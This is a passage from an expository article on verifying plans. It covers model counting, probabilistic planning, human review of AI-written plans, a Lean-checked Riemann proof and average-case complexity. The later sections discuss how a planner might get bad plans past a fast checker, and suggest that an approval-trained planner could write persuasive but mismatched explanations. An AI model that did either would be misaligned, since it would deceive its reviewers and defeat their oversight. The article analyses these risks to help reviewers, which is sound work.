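Importance sampling can estimate the probability of rare failures with fewer runs. The checker draws states from a distribution that makes failures more common. To correct for this, it counts each failure as $P(s)/Q(s)$ instead of 1, where $P(s)$ is the true probability of state $s$ and $Q(s)$ is the probability with which the checker draws it. The average over all runs is correct in expectation as long as $Q$ gives some probability to every possible state from which the plan fails.

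In the reactor example, the checker could draw each valve as closed with probability 0.9. All 20 valves would then be closed in 12 per cent of runs, so 24 runs would be enough for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. Each failure would count as $(0.5/0.9)^{20}$, or about eight millionths, and the average would be around one in a million.

This works because we knew that closed valves were dangerous. If the plan fails only when all the valves are open, the same sampling distribution makes failures about a hundred trillion times rarer than in ordinary sampling. The checker would see none and report a probability of zero. The ideal distribution would draw only states from which the plan fails, each in proportion to its true probability, but to construct it we would need to know those states already, and the purpose of the check is to find them.

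Partial knowledge of a system can be enough to guide the search for a plan's failures. If an engineer knows that the pressure rises with each closed valve, a checker can search for a failure by closing one valve at a time. But if the plan fails only for one arbitrary combination of open and closed valves, and every other combination looks equally safe, the checker has nothing to guide the search.

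### Estimating a rare failure with a SAT solver

A SAT solver can find a failing initial state even if that state is very improbable. It can also help estimate how many failing states exist.

Suppose a plan has 100 unknown yes-or-no facts and fails from $2^{60}$ of the $2^{100}$ states, so its probability of failure is $2^{-40}$ if all states are equally likely. The checker adds parity constraints, each requiring the number of true facts in a randomly chosen set to be odd (or even). Each constraint keeps about half of the remaining failing states, so after 55 constraints only about 32 are left, few enough for the solver to list. Multiplying the number listed by $2^{55}$ gives an estimate of the total number of failing states. The checker finds the right number of constraints by adding them until the list is short enough, and it can repeat the process to reduce the effect of chance.

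The counter ApproxMC works on this principle. It uses CryptoMiniSat, a SAT solver that can apply Gaussian elimination to parity constraints instead of relying on clause learning alone (Fichte and Hecher, 2025, *The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023*).

In theory, estimating a count to within a few per cent of its true value is much easier than computing it exactly. Larry Stockmeyer's work in the 1980s led to the result that a randomised program with access to a perfect SAT solver could make such estimates in polynomial time, however small the share of failing states, but could not compute exact counts in polynomial time unless the polynomial hierarchy collapsed.

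### How exact counters work

Model counting computes how many assignments satisfy a formula. Weighted model counting gives each value of each variable a weight, such as its probability, multiplies the weights within each satisfying assignment, and adds up the results. If the formula encodes that a plan succeeds and the initial facts are independent, the total is the plan's exact chance of success.

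Fichte and Hecher give a small example that we can read as a delivery problem. A delivery succeeds if road $a$ or road $b$ is open and depot $c$ or depot $d$ is staffed, so the formula is $(a \lor b) \land (c \lor d)$. The probabilities of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are 0.75, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6. Nine of the 16 assignments satisfy the formula, and adding up their probabilities gives 0.759. But the two clauses share no variables, so a counter can deal with them separately:

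$$(1 - 0.25 \times 0.7)(1 - 0.2 \times 0.4) = 0.825 \times 0.92 = 0.759.$$

With fifty such clauses there would be $3^{50}$ satisfying assignments, but only fifty factors to multiply.

*gDMC* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how leading counters extend this idea to formulas that don't split as easily into separate parts. A counter first propagates, as a SAT solver does. If the rest of the formula splits into parts with no variables in common, it counts the solutions of each part and multiplies the results. Otherwise it picks a variable, counts the solutions with that variable true and with it false, and adds the two numbers. It stores every result so it can reuse it if the same part appears again. If all the clauses are satisfied and $k$ variables are still free, it counts $2^k$ solutions at once.

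Counting a formula's solutions can be hard even when deciding whether it has any is easy, because a SAT solver can stop at the first solution while a counter has to account for all of them. If every clause has only two literals, for example, a fast algorithm decides whether the formula is satisfiable, but counting its solutions is as hard as counting those of any formula. So if a clause-checking plan is built from two-literal clauses, it is easy to check whether the plan is certain to succeed, but computing its exact probability of success may be intractable.

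Some formulas are easy to count for a different reason. In a hitting formula, any two clauses contain some variable with opposite signs, so no assignment makes both clauses false. Ganian and Szeider (2015), in *Community Structure Inspired Algorithms for SAT and #SAT*, use the fact that such a formula with $n$ variables has exactly

$$2^n - \sum_{C} 2^{\,n-|C|}$$

solutions, where $|C|$ is the number of literals in clause $C$. The eight-clause plan in the first section is an example. Each of its actions succeeds from a different one of the eight initial states, so the plan's chance of success is one eighth for each action included.

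Ganian and Szeider extended this to formulas made up of several hitting formulas with limited connections between them. They defined a parameter that measures how complex the connections are and proved that satisfiability and counting are both fixed-parameter tractable for it. As the parameter grows, running time increases exponentially for satisfiability and doubly exponentially for counting.

### How often they succeed

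Fichte and Hecher report that the best solver in the main track of the 2023 Model Counting Competition, SharpSAT-TD, counted the solutions of 82 of the 100 formulas. A combination of programs that included ApproxMC came second with 79. For ten formulas, no solver produced a count. Many of the counts were far too large to reach by listing solutions. The typical solved formula had around $10^{16}$ solutions, and five had counts that were typically about 39,000 digits long.

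Like the SAT competitions, this test was deliberately hard. The organisers discarded formulas that an older counter could solve within a minute, and aimed for a fifth of the rest to be formulas nobody had yet counted.

Soos and Meel (2025), in *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter*, tested a newer program, Ganak2, on 1,600 formulas from past competitions. With an hour for each formula, it counted 1,121 (70 per cent), compared with 1,032 for the best earlier program. More hardware also helps. Xu and colleagues ran several counters on 128 cores for up to 15 minutes per formula, and their own counter gave near-linear speedups on many of the difficult formulas.

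The competitions are weaker evidence about computing probabilities than about counting, because the organisers repeatedly received no new weighted formulas and used a generator to attach weights to existing ones. Real probabilities might make counting easier or harder. We also have no reliable way to predict which formulas a counter will solve. The formulas solved in 2023 had a median treewidth of at most 67, and the unsolved ones had a median upper bound of 172, but Fichte and Hecher caution that these bounds are too rough to establish a correlation. They found no link with community structure.

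A counter can also give a wrong answer without warning. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a learned clause changes the count for one part of a formula from 3 to 2. The total is still correct at first, because another part has no solutions and the product is zero either way. But if the program stores the 2 and reuses it, the final count may be wrong. Solvers therefore have to check for this case or delete the affected results.

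Certificates offer some protection, as they do for SAT solvers. *count-catcher* (2026) presents a tool that turns counts into theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It cites an experiment by Bryant and colleagues on 180 competition formulas. The counter d4 completed 123 of them within 4,000 seconds each, and Bryant's team confirmed 111 of those counts with its own tools, which relied on an unverified checking program.

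### Plans that only have to work often enough

In conformant probabilistic planning, a plan must reach its goal with at least a required probability $\theta$. Taig and Brafman (2014) compare several planners for such problems in *A Relevance-Based Compilation Method for Conformant Probabilistic Planning*. One of them, Probabilistic-FF, extends Conformant-FF by using weighted model counting to test whether a candidate plan meets this threshold.

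Their own planner avoids computing the plan's probability of success. It first chooses a set of initial states with a combined probability of at least $\theta$, then uses an ordinary conformant planner to find a plan that works from all of them. For a safe with 70 equally likely combinations and a $\theta$ of 0.75, the planner keeps 53 combinations and finds a plan that tries each of them. This took 0.07 seconds, compared with 9.6 seconds for Probabilistic-FF.

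The results on other problems varied. In one delivery problem with two aeroplanes, Probabilistic-FF found no plan within 30 minutes, while Taig and Brafman's planner took 48 seconds. In a grid problem, Probabilistic-FF took 51 seconds and theirs took 721 seconds. These times include both finding the plan and any checks along the way, so checking can't have been the obstacle in the problems the planners solved, though it may have been in some of the others. Taig and Brafman note that computing a goal's probability can require considering every combination of the initial facts relevant to it, and the number of combinations is exponential in a quantity closely related to conformant width.

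A reviewer could use the same idea. If the planner submits a set of initial states along with the plan, the reviewer can compute the probability of the set and use a SAT solver to check whether the plan works from every state in it. The reviewer then has to count only over the initial states and solve one SAT problem, instead of solving a counting problem about the whole plan. For the safe, the count is 53 out of 70. The method is sound, but it may reject good plans, because the set of states from which a plan works doesn't always have a simple description.

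### Deciding whether at least half of the cases succeed

*MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time* (Akmal and Williams, 2021) showed that, for any fixed limit on clause length and any fixed fraction, an algorithm can decide in linear time whether at least that fraction of assignments satisfies a formula. We might expect it to be hard to decide whether more than half of the cases succeed for any expressive kind of formula, because that question defines PP. Unless P equals PP, the result disproves the claim, made in several papers on probabilistic planning and inference, that the question is hard even for formulas with three literals per clause.

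The argument starts with three-literal clauses that share no variables. A random assignment satisfies one such clause with probability $7/8$, and all of six such clauses with probability $(7/8)^6$, or about 45 per cent. If a formula contains six of them, fewer than half of all assignments satisfy it, whatever its other clauses are, so the answer is no. A clause-checking plan succeeds when some clause is false, so any such plan that checks these six clauses works more than half of the time.

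If there aren't six such clauses, the formula must be highly structured. Suppose first that each clause has only two literals. Three separate clauses are then enough to bring the share below half. If the formula doesn't have three, we collect separate clauses until we can't add another, which gives us at most two clauses and four variables. Every other clause contains at least one of these variables, so for each way of setting them, only single-literal clauses remain and the solutions are easy to count.

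When clauses have three literals, fixing such a set of variables leaves two-literal clauses, which are still hard to count. Akmal and Williams therefore look for sunflowers, which are groups of clauses that share a common core and have no other variables in common. For example, fifty clauses might have the form $x \lor y_i \lor z_i$, with different $y_i$ and $z_i$ in each. If $x$ is false, a random assignment satisfies all fifty remaining pairs with a probability of less than one in a million. Requiring $x$ to be true therefore simplifies the formula and hardly changes the count. Akmal and Williams choose these simplifications so that, if the simplified formula falls short of the required fraction, the gap is larger than any fraction the simplifications could have removed, and the original formula must fall short too.

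Small changes to the question bring the hardness back, as the table shows.

| Question about the satisfying assignments | Up to three literals per clause | Up to four literals per clause |
|---|---|---|
| Are they at least half of all assignments? | linear time | linear time |
| Are they more than half? | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Are they at least half, if one extra clause may be of any length? | NP-hard | PP-complete |
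| Are there at least $s$ of them, with $s$ part of the input? | PP-complete | PP-complete |

A long clause has this effect because it can change the count very slightly. Take a formula with three variables, and add one clause, $y_1 \lor y_2 \lor y_3$, on three new variables. The new clause rules out one eighth of the assignments. If exactly four of the eight original assignments were solutions, 28 of the 64 new ones are, which is less than half. If five were solutions, 35 of the new ones are, which is more than half. Asking whether more than half of the original assignments are solutions is therefore the same as asking whether at least half of the new ones are. With $n$ new variables, the clause can separate two counts that differ by a single assignment out of $2^n$. In a clause-checking plan, such a clause corresponds to an action that has an effect only if many facts all have particular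 values, which is very rare.

The linear-time result is also less practical than it sounds. It holds only if the fraction stays fixed as formulas grow, and the algorithm's speed depends on that fraction. To test for a failure rate of at least 0.1 per cent with two-literal clauses, the method above might have to consider 24 separate clauses with three satisfying assignments each, which makes about 280 billion combinations. Sampling would usually be faster, unless the failure rate was extremely close to 0.1 per cent.

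### Which questions are hard in practice

PP-hardness is a good guide to the difficulty of questions that depend on tiny differences in probability, and sampling doesn't help with these. Suppose that a plan has 20 unknown facts and we want to know which of two probabilities is right, when they differ by one initial state in $2^{20}$. By Hoeffding's inequality, sampling would need about 17 trillion random runs for 99.9 per cent confidence, while simulating the plan once from every initial state takes about a million. With a hundred unknown facts, neither method is feasible, and we would have to hope that an exact counter could exploit the structure of the formula that encodes the plan.

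Reviewers seldom need an exact answer. Someone who wants a plan to work at least 99 per cent of the time can usually tolerate some uncertainty about plans that work between 98 and 99 per cent of the time. About 152,000 simulated runs are enough to distinguish a plan above that range from one below it with 99.9 per cent confidence. The probabilities in the model are rarely accurate enough to make a finer distinction meaningful.

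The probability of a rare catastrophic failure is hard to estimate even within a factor of two, which would often be accurate enough for a reviewer. Ordinary sampling takes too many runs, and importance sampling requires knowing where failures are likely. The remaining general method is to have a SAT solver search for failing states and estimate their number, which works only if the solver can handle the formula. For these plans, the coNP-hardness of finding out whether a plan can fail at all is therefore a better guide to the difficulty than the PP-hardness of computing how often it fails.

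## Is a plan that a computer checks easily also easy for people to review?

When the starting situation is fully known and every action has one predictable result, a computer can check a plan by simulating it once. People may still find the plan hard to judge. In one experiment with short plans for everyday tasks, participants trusted flawed plans as often as correct ones.

### What a plan validator does

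VAL, a program that Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox developed, has checked plans for many planning competitions. It reads the plan and descriptions of the available actions, the starting situation and the goal. It keeps a list of the facts that are currently true. At each step, it looks up the action and tests whether all its preconditions are on the list. If they are, it removes the facts that the action makes false and adds the ones it makes true. After the last step, it tests whether the goal holds. If the plan fails, VAL can report which step went wrong and which fact was missing.

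The work at each step depends on how many preconditions and effects the action has, so the running time grows roughly in proportion to the plan's length. If each action has ten preconditions and effects in total, a plan of 100,000 steps takes about a million look-ups, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second.

Suppose a 300-step plan for moving a laboratory includes unplugging a freezer at step 40 to free a socket, and putting samples into the same freezer at step 260. If the storage action requires a running freezer, VAL finds at step 260 that this condition is not met. A person reading step 260 sees an instruction that looks sensible. To notice the mistake, they have to remember step 40 or search back through more than 200 steps.

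VAL can check a plan only if someone has described the actions, the starting state and the goal in a formal language. Many plans come as ordinary text, and whoever translates them may make mistakes.

### Language models as checkers

A language model can read a plan in ordinary text, so it needs no translation, but early models judged plans poorly. In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam, Matthew Marquez and Subbarao Kambhampati asked GPT-4 to check plans for stacking blocks, which VAL can check almost instantly. GPT-4 approved most of the invalid plans. Models of that time weren't much better at producing plans. According to *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), planning experts judged the models' unaided planning ability "rather limited".

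GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model can run a validator instead of judging a plan by reading it. Mathematicians already use AI agents in this way to check proofs. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a check that he ran with the help of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, though separate proof-checking programs produced the result.

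Models have also become useful for finding problems in texts that no validator can read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months when a colleague, Ravi Vakil, posted it online on 20 November. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found in it with the help of AI models.

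When a model reports a problem in a text, people can check the report by reading the relevant passage. They have nothing similar to check when it reports no problems, so they must rely on its record with other texts. Similarly, in conformant planning it is easier to confirm that a plan is invalid than that it is valid.

### An experiment on reviewing plans

He, Demartini and Gadiraju gave people recruited online six tasks each, such as exchanging currency or booking a flight, and analysed the results of 248 participants. For each task, an AI agent based on GPT-3.5 had written a step-by-step plan, which it then carried out in a simulation. Three of the six plans were flawed. About half of the participants could edit the plans and the rest could not. In both groups, some participants let the agent carry out the plans on its own, while others approved or corrected its actions one at a time.

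Before the agent started, participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. The table shows the answers of those who couldn't edit, with a range where the two groups differed. The last column shows how often the agent got the right result when nobody intervened.

| Task | Plan | Participants who trusted it | Correct results without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange two sums of money | flawed | 80–89% | 0% |
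| Repay a credit card | flawed | 79–89% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | flawed | 90–97% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | correct | 94–97% | 95% |
| Book a return flight | correct | 84–87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, these participants trusted both the flawed plans and the correct plans 87 per cent of the time. Trust in the credit card plan was often justified, since that plan usually worked despite its flaw. But the currency plan never worked. It put both exchanges into one step, and the agent could perform only one action per step, so the agent always left one out. The tutorial had explained this rule, and a validator that applied it would have immediately found that the second exchange was missing.

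Letting people edit the plans didn't solve the problem. In the currency task, the share of correct results rose from zero to between 10 and 13 per cent, because a few participants split the faulty step in two. But editing made the correct plans worse on average. When the agent carried out the alarm task on its own, it succeeded 95 per cent of the time with the original plan and 75 per cent after people were allowed to edit it. One participant found the planning stage difficult and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

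The trip to Japan failed for another reason. The plan was correct, but it left the agent to choose an itinerary, and the agent usually chose one that didn't match the request. Nobody could have caught this by reviewing the plan alone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while the agents work, because reviewing outputs doesn't reliably catch their errors. Supervision helped only somewhat with the trip, raising the share of correct results from 6 to 23 per cent among participants who couldn't edit the plan.

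The experiment probably understates what careful professionals can do. The participants were online workers who earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result, and no real money was at stake. All three flawed plans were also for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, but this should have made them easier to distrust, because people tended to trust plans less when they saw more risk.

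### Do better displays help?

More recent studies suggest that showing people more of an agent's work isn't enough to help them review it accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a computer. People who read a detailed log of its steps missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using this display found errors faster. They also felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that a plan is sound.

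Reviewers may also be unaware that they've stopped checking properly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, in which their oversight often lapsed without their noticing.

Some errors are hard for both people and validators to catch. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways to make people think harder about AI-written plans for writing tasks. The researchers planted plausible errors in the plans, such as those that come from misreading the task. A validator might miss this kind of error too. If the planner also writes the formal goal, it may misread the task there as well, and the plan will then be valid for the wrong goal.

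### When there is too much to review

A person who can review one plan well may not be able to review fifty. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they take effect. Deciding whether to accept a pull request is similar to deciding whether a plan should go ahead.

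The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The table shows how the company coped.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

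As the workload grew, the typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but approved twice as many changes without comment. The amount of careful reading each person did therefore hardly changed, whereas faster computers can check more plans in the same time.

Quality did not drop suddenly, however. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix soon after an AI-written change than to submit a new feature. The automated reviews may have caught what people would have caught, or the reviews that people skipped may rarely have found anything. He, Agarwal and colleagues warn that these measures can miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain, so the faults may not have shown up yet.

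### A proof of 17 million lines

One mathematical proof is an extreme example of something computers can check but people can't read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. He published it only in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean version has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. According to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), only one of those files contains comments.

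Checking a proof in Lean resembles checking a plan with a known start, because the checker tests whether each step follows from what came before. A single step can require a very long computation, so checking has no general polynomial time limit. But this proof didn't take long to check. Jay reports that compiling the files took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. An independent checker then went through an exported copy of the proof in less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

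A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the files, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Other tools had confirmed that the theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where experts had already vetted the wording.

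Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true therefore has very little to read. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, two files contain the whole claim. The other 175,185 files only support it. Masullo's 940 pages were written for people to read, but mathematicians had no comparable way to settle whether they were correct.

Reading the claim isn't always so easy. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, says that one project needed more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib to state the Hodge conjecture in Lean. He also found that, of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. A computer can check such code, but the check doesn't establish the main result.

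The goal of a plan is like the statement of a theorem, and a reviewer has to read it just as carefully. Once a computer has checked a proof, nobody needs to read the steps, because they have no effects in the world. But a plan can reach its goal and still do damage that the goal doesn't rule out, so the reviewer has to read the steps too, or else write a goal that rules out every kind of damage that matters.

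### What people could learn from the proof

The checks didn't explain why the theorem is true. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day by how well people had digested them. A readable proof about fluids ranked first, followed by another that was technically readable but needed more work, and then the Riemann proof.

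Readers made some progress in understanding the argument within two days. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and traces the main difficulty to a single estimate about sums over prime numbers. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of AI models, reduces the hypothesis to 13 further statements but doesn't prove any of them outright. People could therefore follow the argument's outline but still depended on the computer for the hardest part.

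On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a much shorter proof of the same theorems. Volunteers had already tried to trim the original by deleting code that the final theorem didn't use, but they could remove at most 8 per cent, and their version never compiled. Sernau's team instead rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines, which an ordinary computer can build in an hour or two. Rubinstein's checks confirmed that it proves the same statements.

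By Jay's rough conversion, the compact edition corresponds to a little under 1,300 pages. A team of specialists could read that much, but nobody could read 250,000 pages. Sernau's team published a different edition for readers, which has about 300,000 lines and includes explanations and a guide to its structure. The shortest version of a proof isn't necessarily the easiest to understand, and the same is probably true of plans.

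### What makes a plan hard for people

Length slows down both computers and people, but people reach their limit much sooner. At ten seconds a line, reading the compact proof once would take more than five weeks of full-time work, and reading the original would take about 24 years. But length can't be the whole explanation, because most people missed the flaw in the currency plan, which had to carry out only two exchanges.

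The formal measures don't capture how familiar a plan's steps are to the reviewer. If someone replaced the name of every action and object in a plan with a nonsense word, VAL would take just as long to check it and the plan's treewidth would stay the same, but a person would no longer know what the steps were for. Even experts face this problem with the Riemann proof because, as the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine, it draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Experience of failure may matter too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that people who had experienced a particular failure by an AI agent rated it as more noticeable than people who hadn't but thought it plausible.

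The formal measures come closer to describing difficulty that comes from interacting parts. He, Demartini and Gadiraju cite earlier work suggesting that most people can keep only five to nine concepts in mind at once, while VAL can keep track of thousands of facts. The laboratory plan is hard to review because step 40 affects step 260, and a reader has to remember step 40 until then. The summaries in a proofdoor similarly measure how much a checker must carry forward from one part of a formula to the next. If a few facts can summarise each stage of a plan, a person can review the stages separately. Conformant width is less useful here because it counts only interactions between unknown facts, so a plan with a known start has a width of zero however much its steps interact.

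Explanations don't affect VAL's verdict, but people may need them to understand a plan. The closest formal counterpart to an explanation is a certificate, such as the breakdown of tasks that makes a hierarchical plan quick to check. A certificate saves the checker from searching, but a person may not understand it.

An explanation can also be wrong even if the plan is valid. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result about fluids doesn't correspond to the written proof. Similarly, a planner could submit a valid plan with an explanation that doesn't match it, and a planner trained on people's approval might learn to write explanations that are merely persuasive.

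A reviewer could guard against this by asking the planner to list the important facts that should be true after each stage. VAL's method can test every item on the list as it steps through the plan. In the laboratory example, a list for the state after step 40 would fail the test if it included "the freezer is running", and a reader would see from a correct list that the freezer was off.

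## Can a planner find the plans that a given checker gets wrong?

To get a bad plan past a fast checker, a planner has to find one that the checker misjudges. If P and NP are different, every fast checker misjudges some plans, but finding one might take far too long. Average-case complexity, which studies how hard problems from a given source typically are, partly answers how long the search takes.

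### Professor Grouse and the young Gauss

In a well-known story, a schoolteacher told a class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, and the young Carl Friedrich Gauss did it almost at once. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) adds a fictional sequel in which the teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge and looks for problems that Gauss can't solve. Grouse has to show the class an answer afterwards, so he needs problems whose solutions are short and easy to check, which are the problems in NP.

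Grouse corresponds to the planner and Gauss to the checker. A clause-checking plan is valid exactly when no assignment satisfies its formula, so if Gauss can't tell whether a formula is satisfiable, he can't tell whether the matching plan is valid.

### What "hard on average" means

Leonid Levin founded the theory of average-case complexity in the 1980s. He paired each problem with a distribution, which gives the probability of every input. A distribution is samplable if a randomised program can generate inputs with those probabilities in polynomial time. Any polynomial-time planner therefore produces a samplable distribution of plans.

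*Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2006) shows with an example that average running time is a poor measure of difficulty. Suppose an algorithm takes $n^2$ steps on every input of length $n$ except one, on which it takes $2^n$. If all $2^n$ inputs are equally likely, the average is only about $n^2 + 1$. But on a machine that squares every running time, the average rises above $2^n$, although the algorithm is still slow on just one input.

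Levin's definition avoids this problem. An algorithm is efficient on average if, for some constant $c > 0$,

$$\Pr[\text{running time} > T] \le \frac{\text{poly}(n)}{T^c},$$

where $\text{poly}(n)$ is some polynomial in $n$. Slow inputs are allowed, but the slower they are, the rarer they must be. If Grouse draws problems at random from such a distribution, he needs at least about $T^c/\text{poly}(n)$ draws to find one that takes Gauss more than $T$ steps.

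### Five possible worlds

Impagliazzo described five worlds, any of which might be ours. They differ mainly in whether anyone can efficiently generate hard problems, and whether anyone can generate them together with their solutions.

| World | Hard problems on demand? | With solutions? | What Grouse can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | no, because NP has none | no | nothing, because Gauss solves every problem |
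| Heuristica | no, although they exist | no | defeat Gauss only after a very long search |
| Pessiland | yes | no | defeat Gauss, but not show the class the answer |
| Minicrypt | yes | yes | defeat Gauss and then show the answer |
| Cryptomania | yes | yes | also agree with another pupil, while Gauss listens, on a problem that only Gauss can't solve |

Minicrypt and Cryptomania are the worlds with one-way functions. A function $f$ is one-way if it is easy to compute but, for almost every random $x$, no efficient algorithm that knows only $f(x)$ can find an input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026) reports that, by September 2026, people had factored RSA numbers, which are such products, up to 896 bits long.

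Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2020), in *Average-case Complexity Through the Lens of Interactive Puzzles*, explain why one-way functions are exactly what Grouse needs. If he has one, he can pick a random $x$, compute $y = f(x)$, and ask Gauss for an input that gives $y$, already knowing that $x$ works. Conversely, if he has a program that generates hard problems with their solutions, the function from the program's random bits to the problem must be one-way. Otherwise, someone could recover bits that produce the problem, rerun the program on them, and read off a solution.

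In Minicrypt or Cryptomania, then, a planner could produce a plan along with an initial state from which it fails, even though no efficient checker could find such a state. In Pessiland, a planner could produce plans that no efficient checker judges reliably, but it couldn't produce them along with initial states from which they fail.

Even in Pessiland, a planner might know that its plans are invalid. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam proved that if some problem in NP is hard on average at almost every size, then an efficient program can generate problems that all have solutions, although no efficient algorithm can find them. A counting argument can guarantee that a solution exists without identifying it. For example, if a program turns every 21-bit input into a 20-bit output, two inputs must share an output. Plans built from such problems would all fail from some initial state, but neither the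 planner nor the checker could identify that state.

In all three of these worlds, a single source of plans would defeat every efficient checker. Bogdanov and Trevisan explain that if any problem in NP is hard on average for some samplable distribution, then so is every NP-hard problem, though possibly for a very unnatural distribution. The theory provides little information about natural problems with natural distributions, so a source of hard plans might produce nothing that looks like a plan for a warehouse.

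### When hard problems are also hard to find

In Heuristica, whether a planner can find plans that its checker gets wrong depends on how much more computing time the planner has. Impagliazzo imagines that Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day, and a year to find one that Gauss can't solve in a month. A planner with about as much computing time as its checker would find no such plans. But a company that let a planner search for three months and allowed one minute for each check would give the planner about 130,000 times as long as the checker.

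Impagliazzo first supposes that no one in real life would solve intractable problems just to make trouble for us, which would make Heuristica as convenient as Algorithmica. He then gives two reasons to doubt this.

Solving one problem can lead to another that takes longer to solve. Suppose each problem takes twice as long to solve as it took to reach, counting the time spent on earlier problems, and each solution immediately suggests the next problem. If the first problem takes an hour to think up, it takes two hours to solve. The second then comes after three hours and takes six to solve. The time to reach a problem triples at each step, so the eleventh comes after 59,049 hours, or nearly seven years. A planner that builds each plan on the checked results of the last could create a similar chain.

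The other reason concerns optimisation. Chip designers want the smallest circuit that does a given job, and they have to verify that it does. An algorithm that verifies most circuits may still fail on the smallest ones, because finding those may take exponential time, so they need not come from any samplable distribution. Similarly, a planner that searches for a long time for the optimal plan may find one unlike those its checker handles well.

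### Has anyone ruled out one of the worlds?

All five worlds were still possible in early December 2026. If we ignore randomised algorithms, a proof that P ≠ NP would rule out Algorithmica and leave the other four. Aaronson wrote in November that nobody knew whether such a proof would come within a week or a year.

Ruling out Heuristica requires showing that if NP is hard in the worst case, it is also hard on average. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies a preliminary version of this question, about the whole polynomial hierarchy instead of NP alone. The best result so far is Shuichi Hirahara's 2021 theorem that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, then each has an algorithm that takes at most $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ steps on every input. This is less than exponential but far more than polynomial.

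Goldberg and colleagues proved that the preliminary question is equivalent to one about compression. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it within a time limit $t$. The task is to distinguish strings that a short program can output within $t$ from strings that no short program can output even within a longer limit. The longer limit is some polynomial in $t$ in the easier version, and only $t$ plus a polynomial in the string's length in the harder one. Heuristica is impossible for the hierarchy if and only if a fast algorithm for the easier version would always lead to one for the harder version. Goldberg and colleagues also proved that relativizing techniques, a large class of standard proof methods, can't establish this.

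The boundary between Heuristica and Pessiland is also unsettled. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) lists as an open question whether a fast method for estimating these program lengths would make NP easy on average. To show that we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania, someone would have to prove that a particular function is one-way, which would also prove P ≠ NP.

For exact counting, though, theorists have linked the worst case to the average case. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) lists the permanent among the problems with such a link. Suppose we want the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix $A$ whose entries are remainders modulo a large prime. We pick a random matrix $R$ and compute the permanents of $A + R, A + 2R, \ldots, A + (n+1)R$. Each of these matrices, taken alone, is completely random. The permanent of $A + tR$ is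 a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n$, so the $n+1$ values determine it, and its value at $t = 0$ is the permanent of $A$. An algorithm that was right on nearly all random matrices could therefore compute the permanent of any matrix.

No one has found a similar argument for NP-complete problems. Bogdanov and Trevisan showed that one broad kind of argument, in which a program prepares all its questions for the average-case algorithm before seeing any answers, would imply that the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

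### A theorem about one checker at a time

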